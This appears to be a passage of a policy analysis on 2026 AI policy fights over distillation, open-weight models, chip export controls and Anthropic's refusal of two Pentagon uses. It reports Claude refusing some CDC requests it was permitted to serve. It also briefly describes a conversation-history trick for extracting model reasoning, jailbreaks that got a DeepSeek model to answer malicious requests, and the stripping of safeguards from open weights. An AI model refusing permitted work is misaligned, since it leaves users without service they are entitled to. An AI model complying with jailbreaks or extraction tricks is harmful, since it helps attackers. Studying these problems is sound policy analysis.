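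Techdirt's sharper objection was that if testing is the right way to catch dangerous models, it catches them however they were trained, so a distillation crackdown adds nothing to safety and only "serves to kneecap cheaper competition". This would be right if Amodei worried only about misuse by criminals, but his main worry is that an authoritarian government will overtake the United States, and American testing can do nothing about a model that a Chinese lab hands privately to the army. He argues that distillation lets Chinese labs build better models than their supply of chips would allow, bringing them within a few months of the American frontier. By that argument, the crackdown has a security purpose, but it also protects Anthropic's revenue and makes the cheap models that many American startups use somewhat worse. Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, for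 example, built a product on one of Moonshot's models.

The two sides are closer on distillation than their tone suggests. The letter's signatories call it a normal technique but say that "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" should deal with unlawful copying, and Amodei says he wants the same. It will be hard to separate lawful distillation from unlawful copying. Text written by Claude and ChatGPT is now all over the internet, so a developer who trained on ordinary web pages might struggle to prove that it had not distilled anything. Advocates of open models told Axios that treating distillation as theft could in effect restrict independently developed models.

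Companies can partly protect their models without a new law. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from altering a conversation's history, a trick for extracting the model's reasoning. But Amodei concedes in a footnote to his post, described in PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*, that the company often spots the accounts responsible only after they have extracted a great deal, and that new fake accounts keep replacing the old ones.

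### How a neutral rule can exclude open models

A rule can make open weights illegal without mentioning them, by requiring something that only the owner of a closed model can do.

| Duty | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Possible | Possible, but the tester should assume that users will remove the safeguards |
| Watch for misuse | The developer can inspect requests | The developer can't see what happens on other people's computers |
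| Repair a safeguard | The change reaches every user | It reaches only those who choose to install it |
| Withdraw the model | The developer switches it off | Impossible once others have copies |

Sacks based his August 2026 argument on the last row. On the *All-In* podcast, he called a proposed self-regulatory body a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI". FINRA is the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) reports that he expected the body to begin with voluntary standards and testing, which Congress would later make compulsory. Regulators would then demand the same safety standards of open and closed models. Developers of open models would fail them, because nobody can monitor an open model centrally or roll it back, and the government could have open models "shut off".

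Most of Sacks's warning is a forecast, but the first half is believable. In June, a voluntary federal programme turned into something close to compulsory approval within a month. The second half describes a real problem, but whether it occurs depends on how legislators write the rule. California's SB 1047 at first seemed to require developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model, which would have ruled out open release. Wiener then fixed this by amending a few words so that the requirement covered only copies under a developer's control.

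A limit on risk is harder to fix than a duty to monitor or recall. Suppose that a closed and an open model are equally capable, and that their safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests. Of 1,000 such requests, the closed model would answer ten, but anyone who stripped the safeguards from the open model could get answers to all 1,000. A regulator that allowed no more than 50 would approve the closed model and block the open one under the same standard. That rule would benefit closed labs, but it would reflect a real difference in danger. An open model that lacked the knowledge to answer the requests would pass, whereas a duty to monitor users would exclude even harmless open models.

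OpenAI has shown how a developer might test an open model fairly. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained them to be as good as it could at dangerous biology and hacking. Even then, they performed worse than its closed model o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk. This kind of test costs more than an ordinary one, and it can't cover every improvement others make later. A cautious regulator would therefore want a margin of safety, which would burden open developers.

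According to Kahn, Amodei says he favours rules that "leave room for open-weights models" but deal with their particular dangers. In his July post, Amodei suggested using tests to determine whether open models are riskier, and cited research by Anthropic and AE Studio, an outside firm, on ways to train them more safely. That is a reasonable position, but Anthropic won't have answered Sacks until it specifies what an open developer would have to do after release. Its June framework offered, as one option, a power to restrict models already in use. That power would be useless against weights that thousands of people had downloaded, so regulators would have good reason to be stricter before release.

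Researchers and startups fear a cruder measure, an outright ban on Chinese models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing these models would be a "big problem for doing research", because scientists can modify and study open models far more freely than closed ones. Tracing how a model arrives at an answer requires its parameters, which OpenAI and Anthropic don't release for their best models. Nearly 200 American startups warned that a ban would put hundreds of companies out of business and leave their market to Anthropic (Constantin (2026), in *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). Both warnings concern a ban that officials considered, and neither applies directly to the testing that Amodei requested.

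### What released weights add to the danger

The signatories of the July letter, who support open weights, acknowledged that once a developer releases weights they are "beyond the original developer's control", and that modified versions are hard to trace. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, put the cost of removing the safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing.

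Some open models have weak safeguards to begin with. In one test, a DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when evaluators used a jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American models (TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026)). The result applies only to the versions tested, reflects DeepSeek's safety training more than openness, and doesn't show how useful the answers were. The relevant measure for policy is how much more harm someone could do with the open model than with the tools they already had.

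The best public evidence on this concerns hacking. In July, the British and American government testing institutes jointly tested Kimi K3. They used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark that scores models on 16 steps towards breaking into software. K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, an earlier Chinese open model. On 41 tasks involving a component of the Chrome browser, K3 never reached the final step of running its own code, while the strongest comparison models reached it on an average of 20 tasks. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* adds that K3 completed an attack on a simulated company network, though the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with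 any of this.

K3 was therefore less capable at hacking than its general rankings suggested, and its release added only modestly to what attackers could already download. But within two months, in September, an American frontier lab found that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, according to the House report. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The lab had a commercial interest in the finding, but the US standards agency, NIST, also called Zhipu's model the most capable open model for hacking so far.

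The committees concluded that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity, but by their own figures the gap was five months, only slightly smaller. Britain's AI Security Institute, however, found that the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models narrowed in the first part of 2026, as Anthropic's Jack Clark reported in *Import AI 465* (2026). The more worrying change is that a model from five months ago can now find and exploit serious flaws, whereas in 2024 a model that old was a mediocre programmer.

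The letter's signatories reply that defenders need strong models too, and that many people examining an open model will find its weaknesses sooner. Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, argues that defenders need a better model than the attackers have, and need it first, so they can repair their systems before the attacks begin. Open release can at most give them an equal one. His argument is persuasive for the first few months after a new capability appears. A browser maker can send a repair to most users within days, but a hospital may run old software for years, so a five-month head start helps the browser maker much more than the hospital. Later, openness helps defenders who can't afford closed models or don't qualify for special access to them.

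In late September and early October, someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to press accounts cited by the House committees, the attacker used a Chinese open-source security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This suggests that criminals have begun to use open models in real attacks, although the breaches might have succeeded without one. Attackers have also misused closed models, but a company that runs a closed model can ban the attacker's account when it notices.

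The case for biological risk still rests more on argument than on published results. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone make a virus much faster than the world could produce and distribute a vaccine. Techdirt complained that he offered little evidence for this. Such a gap in speed is plausible, but whether any current open model is capable enough to matter needs to be tested.

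### The open-model market and China

The critics' national security argument is that if American rules discourage open release, companies everywhere will build on cheap Chinese models instead. Many American companies already do. Airbnb told House investigators that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen, which help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise some 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, spending at least $5,000 on each, and estimated that replacing one of them could take six months (IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026)).

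Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so spending figures leave out most of this use. Website traffic figures leave it out too. DeepSeek's share of visits to AI platforms fell from 5.3 to 4.0 per cent in the year to June 2026, but that share doesn't count Airbnb's customers, who talk to models on servers in the United States and never visit a Chinese website.

The committees found that no American open model matched the Chinese models' combination of price and performance. American restrictions on open models can't be the cause, because there were none. The best American labs can earn more by selling access to their models than by releasing them openly, while the committees say Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with help from state funds and subsidised computing. Lobbying by OpenAI and Anthropic did not cause the United States to lose this market to China, though a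 badly written testing law could make it harder to win back.

Dependence on an open model is also less dangerous than dependence on a closed one in that users can keep running the copies they have. The committees compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress spent $5 billion helping carriers remove. But neither Beijing nor Alibaba can switch off or recall the copies of Qwen on Airbnb's servers, whereas Washington made Fable unavailable in an evening. China could still refuse to release the next version, and some developers have already tightened the licence terms for large commercial users. A model might also contain hidden flaws that ordinary tests miss, and moving it to an American server would not remove them.

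Washington is leaning towards subsidy and disclosure. After the outcry in Silicon Valley, the administration set aside sanctions and bans for now and turned to making American models more competitive, The Decoder reported. The House committees want an American open-weight programme and a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The administration has considered making companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI, Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Barring Chinese models from federal contract work would help OpenAI and Anthropic by removing cheap competitors, but it would also help any American company that released a good open model.

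The opposing argument, that releasing open models gives America's adversaries new capabilities, is weak for most American open models today. China makes the strongest open models, and a criminal who couldn't download an American one could download Kimi. Blocking an American model that was no better at hacking than Kimi would deprive American businesses of an inexpensive tool while barely hindering attackers. The argument is strong when an American lab wants to release a model well ahead of every available open model. Releasing the weights of Mythos Preview in April would have given attackers and Chinese developers five months of access that they did not otherwise have.

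A testing law could account for this by comparing each new model with the best one already available to download. That standard would allow the release of an American model no more dangerous than Kimi, and in April it would have blocked an open release of Mythos Preview. It would also loosen whenever a Chinese developer released a stronger open model, however dangerous that model was. Amodei acknowledges the difficulty in his July post, writing that testing would have to be global to be effective and that "even the CCP would need to be on board".

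## Export controls on AI chips

A shortage of chips limits what a Chinese lab can build whether or not Beijing agrees, while American testing rules can't bind that lab at all. Anthropic has asked for export controls on AI chips more consistently than for any other policy in this dispute. Miller and Sacks criticize the company for this. Miller argues that the controls pushed China to build its own chip industry.

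Both sides of the debate over chip exports appeal to national security. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the country does best when the world's AI runs on American technology (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). At the same hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of raising Nvidia's profits by "putting America's national security at risk" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Nvidia therefore faces the same charge as Anthropic, that it lobbies for its own profit at the country's expense.

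### What Anthropic asks for

Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told senators in December 2025 that advanced chips and the tools to make them are "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. China lags in chips but is ahead in most other things that AI needs. In 2024 it added more than ten times as much generating capacity as the United States, it trains far more scientists and engineers, and its manufacturing base is over twice as large.

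He asked for three kinds of control. The first would keep Nvidia's best chips, and nearly comparable ones such as the H200, out of China. The second would tighten limits on chipmaking machines, which he considered more durable leverage because a country can stockpile or smuggle chips but can hardly smuggle a whole production line. The third would stop Chinese companies from renting American chips and models through data centres abroad.

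Amodei's reasoning goes back to his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, written after the Chinese lab DeepSeek matched some American models at low cost, which many people took as proof that the controls had failed. He argued that cheaper training leads labs to train bigger models, and that AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips, which well-enforced controls could keep from China. In June 2026, he wrote that a nation three years behind in powerful AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. He called two bills then before Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, "a good first step".

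*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales to China of chips in the class of Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H200's, for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to stop licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, and would give allied governments 150 days to align their controls with those of the United States. A third bill, the Chip Security Act, would require companies to track advanced chips after export. By 9 December the House had included all three in its final version of the annual defence bill, according to *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026).

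### Nvidia, Anthropic and the rest of the industry

Anthropic's quarrel with Nvidia became public in the spring of 2025. On 30 April Anthropic defended the diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips issued in the Biden administration's last days, and asked for a lower limit on what most countries could buy without review. As evidence of smuggling, it cited chips hidden in fake baby bumps and packed with live lobsters. An Nvidia spokesperson called these "tall tales" and added that "America cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI".

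Customs officers had in fact caught both smugglers, one with 202 Intel processors under a false stomach and the other with 70 graphics cards among lobsters. These examples were true but weak, because neither haul would have helped anyone train a frontier model. Nvidia was still wrong about whether AI chips were being smuggled. Huang said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but at the hearing in December 2026 he conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*).

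The other big companies fall between these two.

| Company | Main business | Position on chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | Lobbied for years for looser controls |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing | Opposed the diffusion rule's caps on friendly countries; backed a 2025 bill giving American buyers first call on chips |
| Google | Advertising, cloud, models, its own chips | Said in 2025 that the rules put too heavy a burden on American cloud companies |
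| OpenAI | Access to models | Wanted to keep the diffusion rule but put more countries in its top tier; Altman doubted in August 2025 that controls would work |
| Anthropic | Access to models | Wants stricter controls; supports all three bills |

In September 2026 the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, asked Congress to drop the three bills, and Anthropic resigned from the council. The council claimed a "broad consensus" among its members, according to *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026). This is weak evidence of what Google or OpenAI wants, since a member can let the council send a letter without caring much about it. Outside the industry, the conservative groups Heritage Action and American Compass also support the bills, as does Warren.

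Nvidia's lobbying has had clearer results than Anthropic's. Senator Jim Banks said Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists against his 2025 bill, the GAIN AI Act, which negotiators dropped from that year's defence package after the White House took Nvidia's side. The decision to allow H200 sales also followed months of lobbying by Huang, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports. Anthropic had opposed those sales and lost. The bills it supports gained ground in late 2026 largely because of a scandal at Nvidia. Huang had resigned briefly in November over an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer that prosecutors are investigating over chip smuggling. (Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.)

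### The rules since 2022

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Commerce bars sales to China of the fastest AI chips. Nvidia designs the H800, with slower links between chips, to stay within the limits |
| October 2023 | Commerce bars the H800 too. Nvidia designs the much slower H20 |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the diffusion rule, with few limits for 18 allies and caps for most other countries |
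| April 2025 | The Trump administration halts H20 sales |
| May 2025 | It announces that it won't enforce the diffusion rule |
| July 2025 | It lets H20 sales resume |
| December 2025 | Trump says that approved Chinese customers may buy the H200 |
| January 2026 | Commerce starts to consider H200 licences case by case |
| November 2026 | Commerce restricts remote access and formally repeals most of the diffusion rule. Nvidia stops shipping H200s to China |

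The first version of the controls had an obvious gap. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China, and DeepSeek used about 2,000 of them to train the model that alarmed Washington in early 2025. The H20 was a harder case. It does arithmetic at about 15 per cent of the speed of Nvidia's H100, which makes it poor for training, but it moves data in and out of memory faster than the H100, which makes it good for running a finished model. The administration changed its mind about the H20 twice within three months, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The changes reflected uncertainty about whether the controls should prevent China from training models or from running them.

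The H200 is as fast as the H100 and has better memory. Under Trump's arrangement, the chips passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China, and the US government collected a 25 per cent tariff on them.

The rule of November 2026 deals with rented chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for chips going to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. Commerce defines "significant" by a chip's total processing performance, which is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores 15,832.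 The rule applies above 12 million, or

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H200s.

If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 758 of them would take more than ten years to do the 10²⁶ operations that California uses to define a frontier model. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough chips to run an ordinary business, but not enough in one place to train a frontier model. Commerce counts linked data centres together, so a customer can't split the job between two connected sites.

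### Testing the critics' argument

The critics' case has three steps.

1. Nvidia loses Chinese sales and so has less to spend on research.
2. Chinese companies that can't buy American chips buy Chinese ones, and their orders help Huawei and others to improve.
3. Other countries adopt the improved Chinese chips, and America loses its place at the centre of the world's AI industry.

The argument's first step has not held so far. Nvidia spent about $5.3 billion on research in the year before the controls began and $12.9 billion three years later. In the quarter it reported in November 2026, it had revenue of $115.8 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, and net income of $65.3 billion. Licensed sales to China of Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, brought in $2.4 billion, about 2 per cent of that revenue.

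Sales to China don't include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia spent roughly a tenth of its revenue on research in the year to January 2025. If it lost the full $62 billion and cut research by a tenth of that, the cut would be $6.2 billion, or about nine days' profit. The actual cut would probably be smaller, because Colette Kress, who ran the company while Huang was away, said the backlog of orders for newer chips would make up for lost Chinese demand. While there is a backlog, Nvidia can sell the chips that don't go to China to other buyers. Lost sales would start to hurt if the AI boom ended. They already matter more to ASML, which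 expects China to provide about a fifth of its revenue this year.

The second step is partly right. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. Chinese internet companies had preferred Nvidia, and Huawei would have struggled to win them as customers without the controls. A chipmaker learns from large, demanding customers, so the controls probably sped up Chinese chip design.

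But Beijing had decided to build a chip industry long before 2022. Its Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015, included targets for making most of its own chips. The national chip investment fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, another 204 billion in 2019, and 344 billion in 2024, after the controls. Roughly half the money thus came before the policy that Miller blames for it, though the 2019 round may have been partly a response to earlier American sanctions on the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei. Huawei launched its first Ascend AI chip for data centres in 2018.

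The H200 is a rough test of what China does when it can buy US chips. By July 2026, half a year after Washington began considering licences, Kessler told the House that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Beijing had been holding them up. In August it approved first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, but most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). In November, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them into the mainland.

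That number may be too high, or may include many chips that Nvidia had not yet booked as sales. At a hypothetical $30,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times Nvidia's licensed Chinese sales for the quarter. Still, Chinese companies wanted to buy the chips and their government held them back. Even Sacks, who had favoured selling to China, said in December 2025 that "they're rejecting our chips" to become independent. Beijing might have been more open to the chips if Washington had never imposed controls, but relaxing the controls in 2026 did not restore the market that critics say they destroyed.

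There is little evidence yet for the third step. Kessler told Congress in 2025 that Huawei would deliver most of its AI chips inside China, where demand exceeds supply, so few are left to export. The spread of Chinese open-weight models doesn't prove that Chinese chips are spreading either. Airbnb, for example, runs Alibaba's model on servers in the United States.

The critics have a better argument about third countries. The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States. A Malaysian data-centre company may now need permission for chips that Microsoft can install in the same city without it. This gives the local company a reason to look for another supplier, as it does companies in neighbouring countries that expect to be covered next. Microsoft made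 a similar objection to the diffusion rule's caps in 2025, warning that they would push friendly countries towards China. The warning was self-interested, since Microsoft builds data centres in those countries, but it was also sensible. It does not support selling chips to China itself.

### Testing the defenders' argument

Anthropic and other supporters of the controls reason in this way.

1. Computing power limits how good a lab's models are and how many people can use them.
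2. China can't make enough good chips and can't easily get them elsewhere.
3. The United States therefore stays ahead for longer.

Chinese developers say that a lack of computing power holds them back. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 report on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek attributed gaps in the model's knowledge to training with less computation. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. Developers everywhere complain about a lack of chips, and these ones would have liked the controls lifted. But their complaints are more credible because admitting weakness is bad for business and unpopular with Beijing.

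The second step depends on how good China's chips are and how many it can make. Chhabra said in late 2025 that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best. That is close to the published specifications. Huawei's Ascend 910C does about 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with roughly 1,000 trillion for Nvidia's H200 and 2,250 to 2,500 trillion for its B200, a Blackwell chip.

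He also said that producers made American-designed chips in far greater numbers, "likely by two orders of magnitude", or a hundredfold. That looks too high for the number of chips. Commerce estimated that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025, and in October 2025 Huang said Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwell processors in a year. That is 30 times Huawei's maximum, or 15 times if Nvidia was counting the two halves of each chip separately. Multiplying by the fourfold difference in quality gives 60 to 120 times as much computing power, so a hundredfold difference in total computing power is believable.

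The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei made about 800,000 AI chips in 2025, four times the official estimate, partly because Huawei had used front companies to obtain millions of chip components from TSMC in Taiwan. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who had worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, estimated that Huawei's total output of computing power was about 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 and forecast that it would be 2 per cent in 2027. He argued that China was improving, but more slowly than Nvidia. China's main obstacles were the chipmaking machines it couldn't buy and a shortage of high-speed memory. The controls on chipmaking tools did much to create both obstacles, and they did more to hold China back than the controls on finished chips.

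China also gets chips by smuggling and renting them. In a 2025 report, the Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If the central estimate is right, smuggling supplied nearly as many chips that year as Commerce thought Huawei could make in 2025, and the smuggled chips were better. Renting may matter even more. Technopolis News, a minor outlet, reported signs that every leading Chinese model had been trained on banned Blackwell chips, but didn't say what the signs were. An export lawyer it quoted thought the training might have happened in data centres outside China. The Senate committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, also cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

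### How much time the controls buy

How far Chinese models trail American ones is the most direct measure of the controls' success, but also the easiest to misread. The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by about seven months on average between 2023 and the end of 2025. In September 2026, the House committees that investigated Chinese models put the gap in hacking ability at five months. Critics see such a short lead as failure, but the right comparison is the one Chhabra raises, with where the United States would be without the controls.

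A simple model gives a rough answer. According to Epoch, the computation used to train frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year, while better methods cut the amount needed for a given result by about two-thirds. Together, these make effective computing power grow about 13.5 times a year (4.5 × 3). If two countries have equally good methods and one has *k* times as much computing power, the other trails by

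ln *k* ÷ ln 13.5 years.

China would trail America by about 11 months if it had a tenth of America's computing power, and by 14 months if it had a twentieth, which is McGuire's figure for Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's. Each doubling of China's supply would shorten the gap by about three months.

By the formula, the actual gap of roughly seven months corresponds to China having between a fifth and a quarter of America's computing power. China is doing better than its own chip production would allow, probably because of chips bought before each ban, smuggled and rented chips, and distillation. A leading Chinese lab may also get a larger share of its country's chips than an American one does. So the controls probably extend the American lead, but only by months, and leaks have perhaps halved the effect that perfect controls could have had. For the three-year gap in Amodei's comparison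 with medieval swordsmen, China would need to have about 1/2,500 of the United States' computing power, which no export control could achieve.

A lead of a few months could still be valuable because it would allow time to repair software before attackers catch up. The lead may also grow if AI begins to automate AI research, although a rival that can copy published methods and distil models might keep closing the gap.

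A chip shortage limits how much AI a country can use more than it limits how good its models are. A country can make up for some missing chips by copying an efficient training method, but with a tenth of the chips it can run only about a tenth as many copies of the same model. Amodei imagines a country with 100 million AI "geniuses" in its data centres, working on everything from drones to military strategy. A rival with the same model and a tenth of the chips would have 10 million, a difference that wouldn't appear in any ranking of models.

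This is a reason to worry about the H200 sales. At the rate assumed earlier, the 600,000 chips reportedly waiting in Hong Kong could carry out a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about five days. If Beijing changed its mind and let them in, Chinese labs would gain more computing power than Huawei's entire 2025 output. This holds even under SemiAnalysis's higher estimate of how many chips Huawei made, if only three-quarters of them worked. That fraction is hypothetical, but Huawei's early chips did have reliability problems. The critics promised that sales would make China dependent on American technology, but Beijing has shown that it won't allow much dependence.

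### Who profits from scarcity

Anthropic would gain commercially from the controls even if they did nothing for national security. The controls slow Chinese labs whose cheap models compete with Claude, and they remove wealthy bidders for chips that American labs can't buy enough of. In Salop and Scheffman's terms, the controls raise foreign rivals' costs a great deal while barely raising Anthropic's. OpenAI would gain in the same ways but has been much less enthusiastic about the controls, so commercial interest alone doesn't explain Anthropic's position.

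The company's views have also hurt it commercially and politically. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned from China, and Amodei later said this had cost several hundred million dollars in revenue. Anthropic's sales were then about $5 billion a year. Its stance has antagonised Nvidia, which supplies some of its chips and agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in it. Most of all, it has put Anthropic at odds with an administration that wanted to sell the H200.

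One request in Chhabra's testimony fits the accusation better than the chip controls do. Anthropic had already given up its own Chinese-owned customers when it suggested that Congress and the administration consider restricting Chinese companies' access to frontier models "across the AI sector". This would stop competitors such as OpenAI and Google from earning the money that Anthropic had refused. There is also a security argument for the restriction, because customers turned away by only one lab can go to another.

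## Company limits on military and surveillance use

Anthropic has turned away Chinese-owned companies as customers, and in February 2026 it also refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for two purposes. The Trump administration then declared the company a risk to national security. Critics usually say that the rules Anthropic supports will hurt American defence indirectly, but in this case the company directly limited what the armed forces could do with its product.

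Anthropic began by setting conditions on a sale, which is not lobbying because it requires nothing from a legislature. Amodei also argued for limits in essays and interviews, and in June 2026 he asked for laws that would bind every supplier. Someone could reasonably object to the contract terms and still support the laws.

### Two refusals and an ultimatum

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out a mostly undisputed history. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. By January 2026, the military's terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. The two remaining prohibitions were on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets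 without a person approving each attack. While both were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (formerly Defense), ordered that every AI contract include "any lawful use" language. *When the court said Orwellian* quotes his department's new AI strategy as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

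Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 pm on the 27th to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradict each other because together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and too valuable to give up.

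Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The Pentagon then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation letter, Under Secretary Emil Michael was still emailing Amodei draft contract language and telling him "we are very close here".

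### What the other labs accepted

| Company | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Prohibited | Mass surveillance prohibited |
| OpenAI | Prohibited where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Intentional domestic surveillance prohibited, including with purchased data |
| Google | Should not happen without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no veto | The same |
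| xAI | Any lawful use | Any lawful use |

xAI agreed to the Pentagon's terms in February, before the deadline. OpenAI announced its deal hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, and it published the main clauses. Google's terms are known only from an April report in The Information, so that row is less certain than the others.

OpenAI's limit on weapons depends on Pentagon policy. A standing directive requires commanders to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons, and the department can rewrite it. If the department loosened the directive, OpenAI's prohibition would weaken too, while Anthropic's would have stayed the same. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He later apologised for the memo's tone.

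On surveillance, OpenAI ended up close to Anthropic's position. After a public outcry, it amended the contract in early March to prohibit "intentional" tracking of Americans, including with data bought from private companies, though the word "intentional" leaves some room for argument. Within days of blacklisting Anthropic, the Pentagon had accepted a version of one of the two limits it had called intolerable.

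OpenAI also kept more practical control over its models than Anthropic had. It said it would run them only in the cloud, behind safety filters it controls. Anthropic handed its military models over to the Pentagon or a contractor, could not see how they were used, and had no technical means of enforcing its two prohibitions. If the Pentagon feared that a supplier would interfere during an operation, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried it at least as much as Anthropic's.

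### Evidence of impaired missions

The Pentagon's case relies on three incidents. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests the agency was unhappy with the result.

The second incident followed the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive reportedly asked Palantir, a contractor that supplies Claude to the military, about the model's role. Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might make Claude stop working, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic said there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not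 object to Claude's use in the raid. The question did not impair the raid, but an officer planning another one might well wonder what Anthropic would do.

The third incident is the most serious in principle. Michael testified that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. No commander could accept that during a missile attack. In practice, though, the limits were only contract terms, so an officer in an emergency could have used Claude first and left any contract dispute for the lawyers to resolve later.

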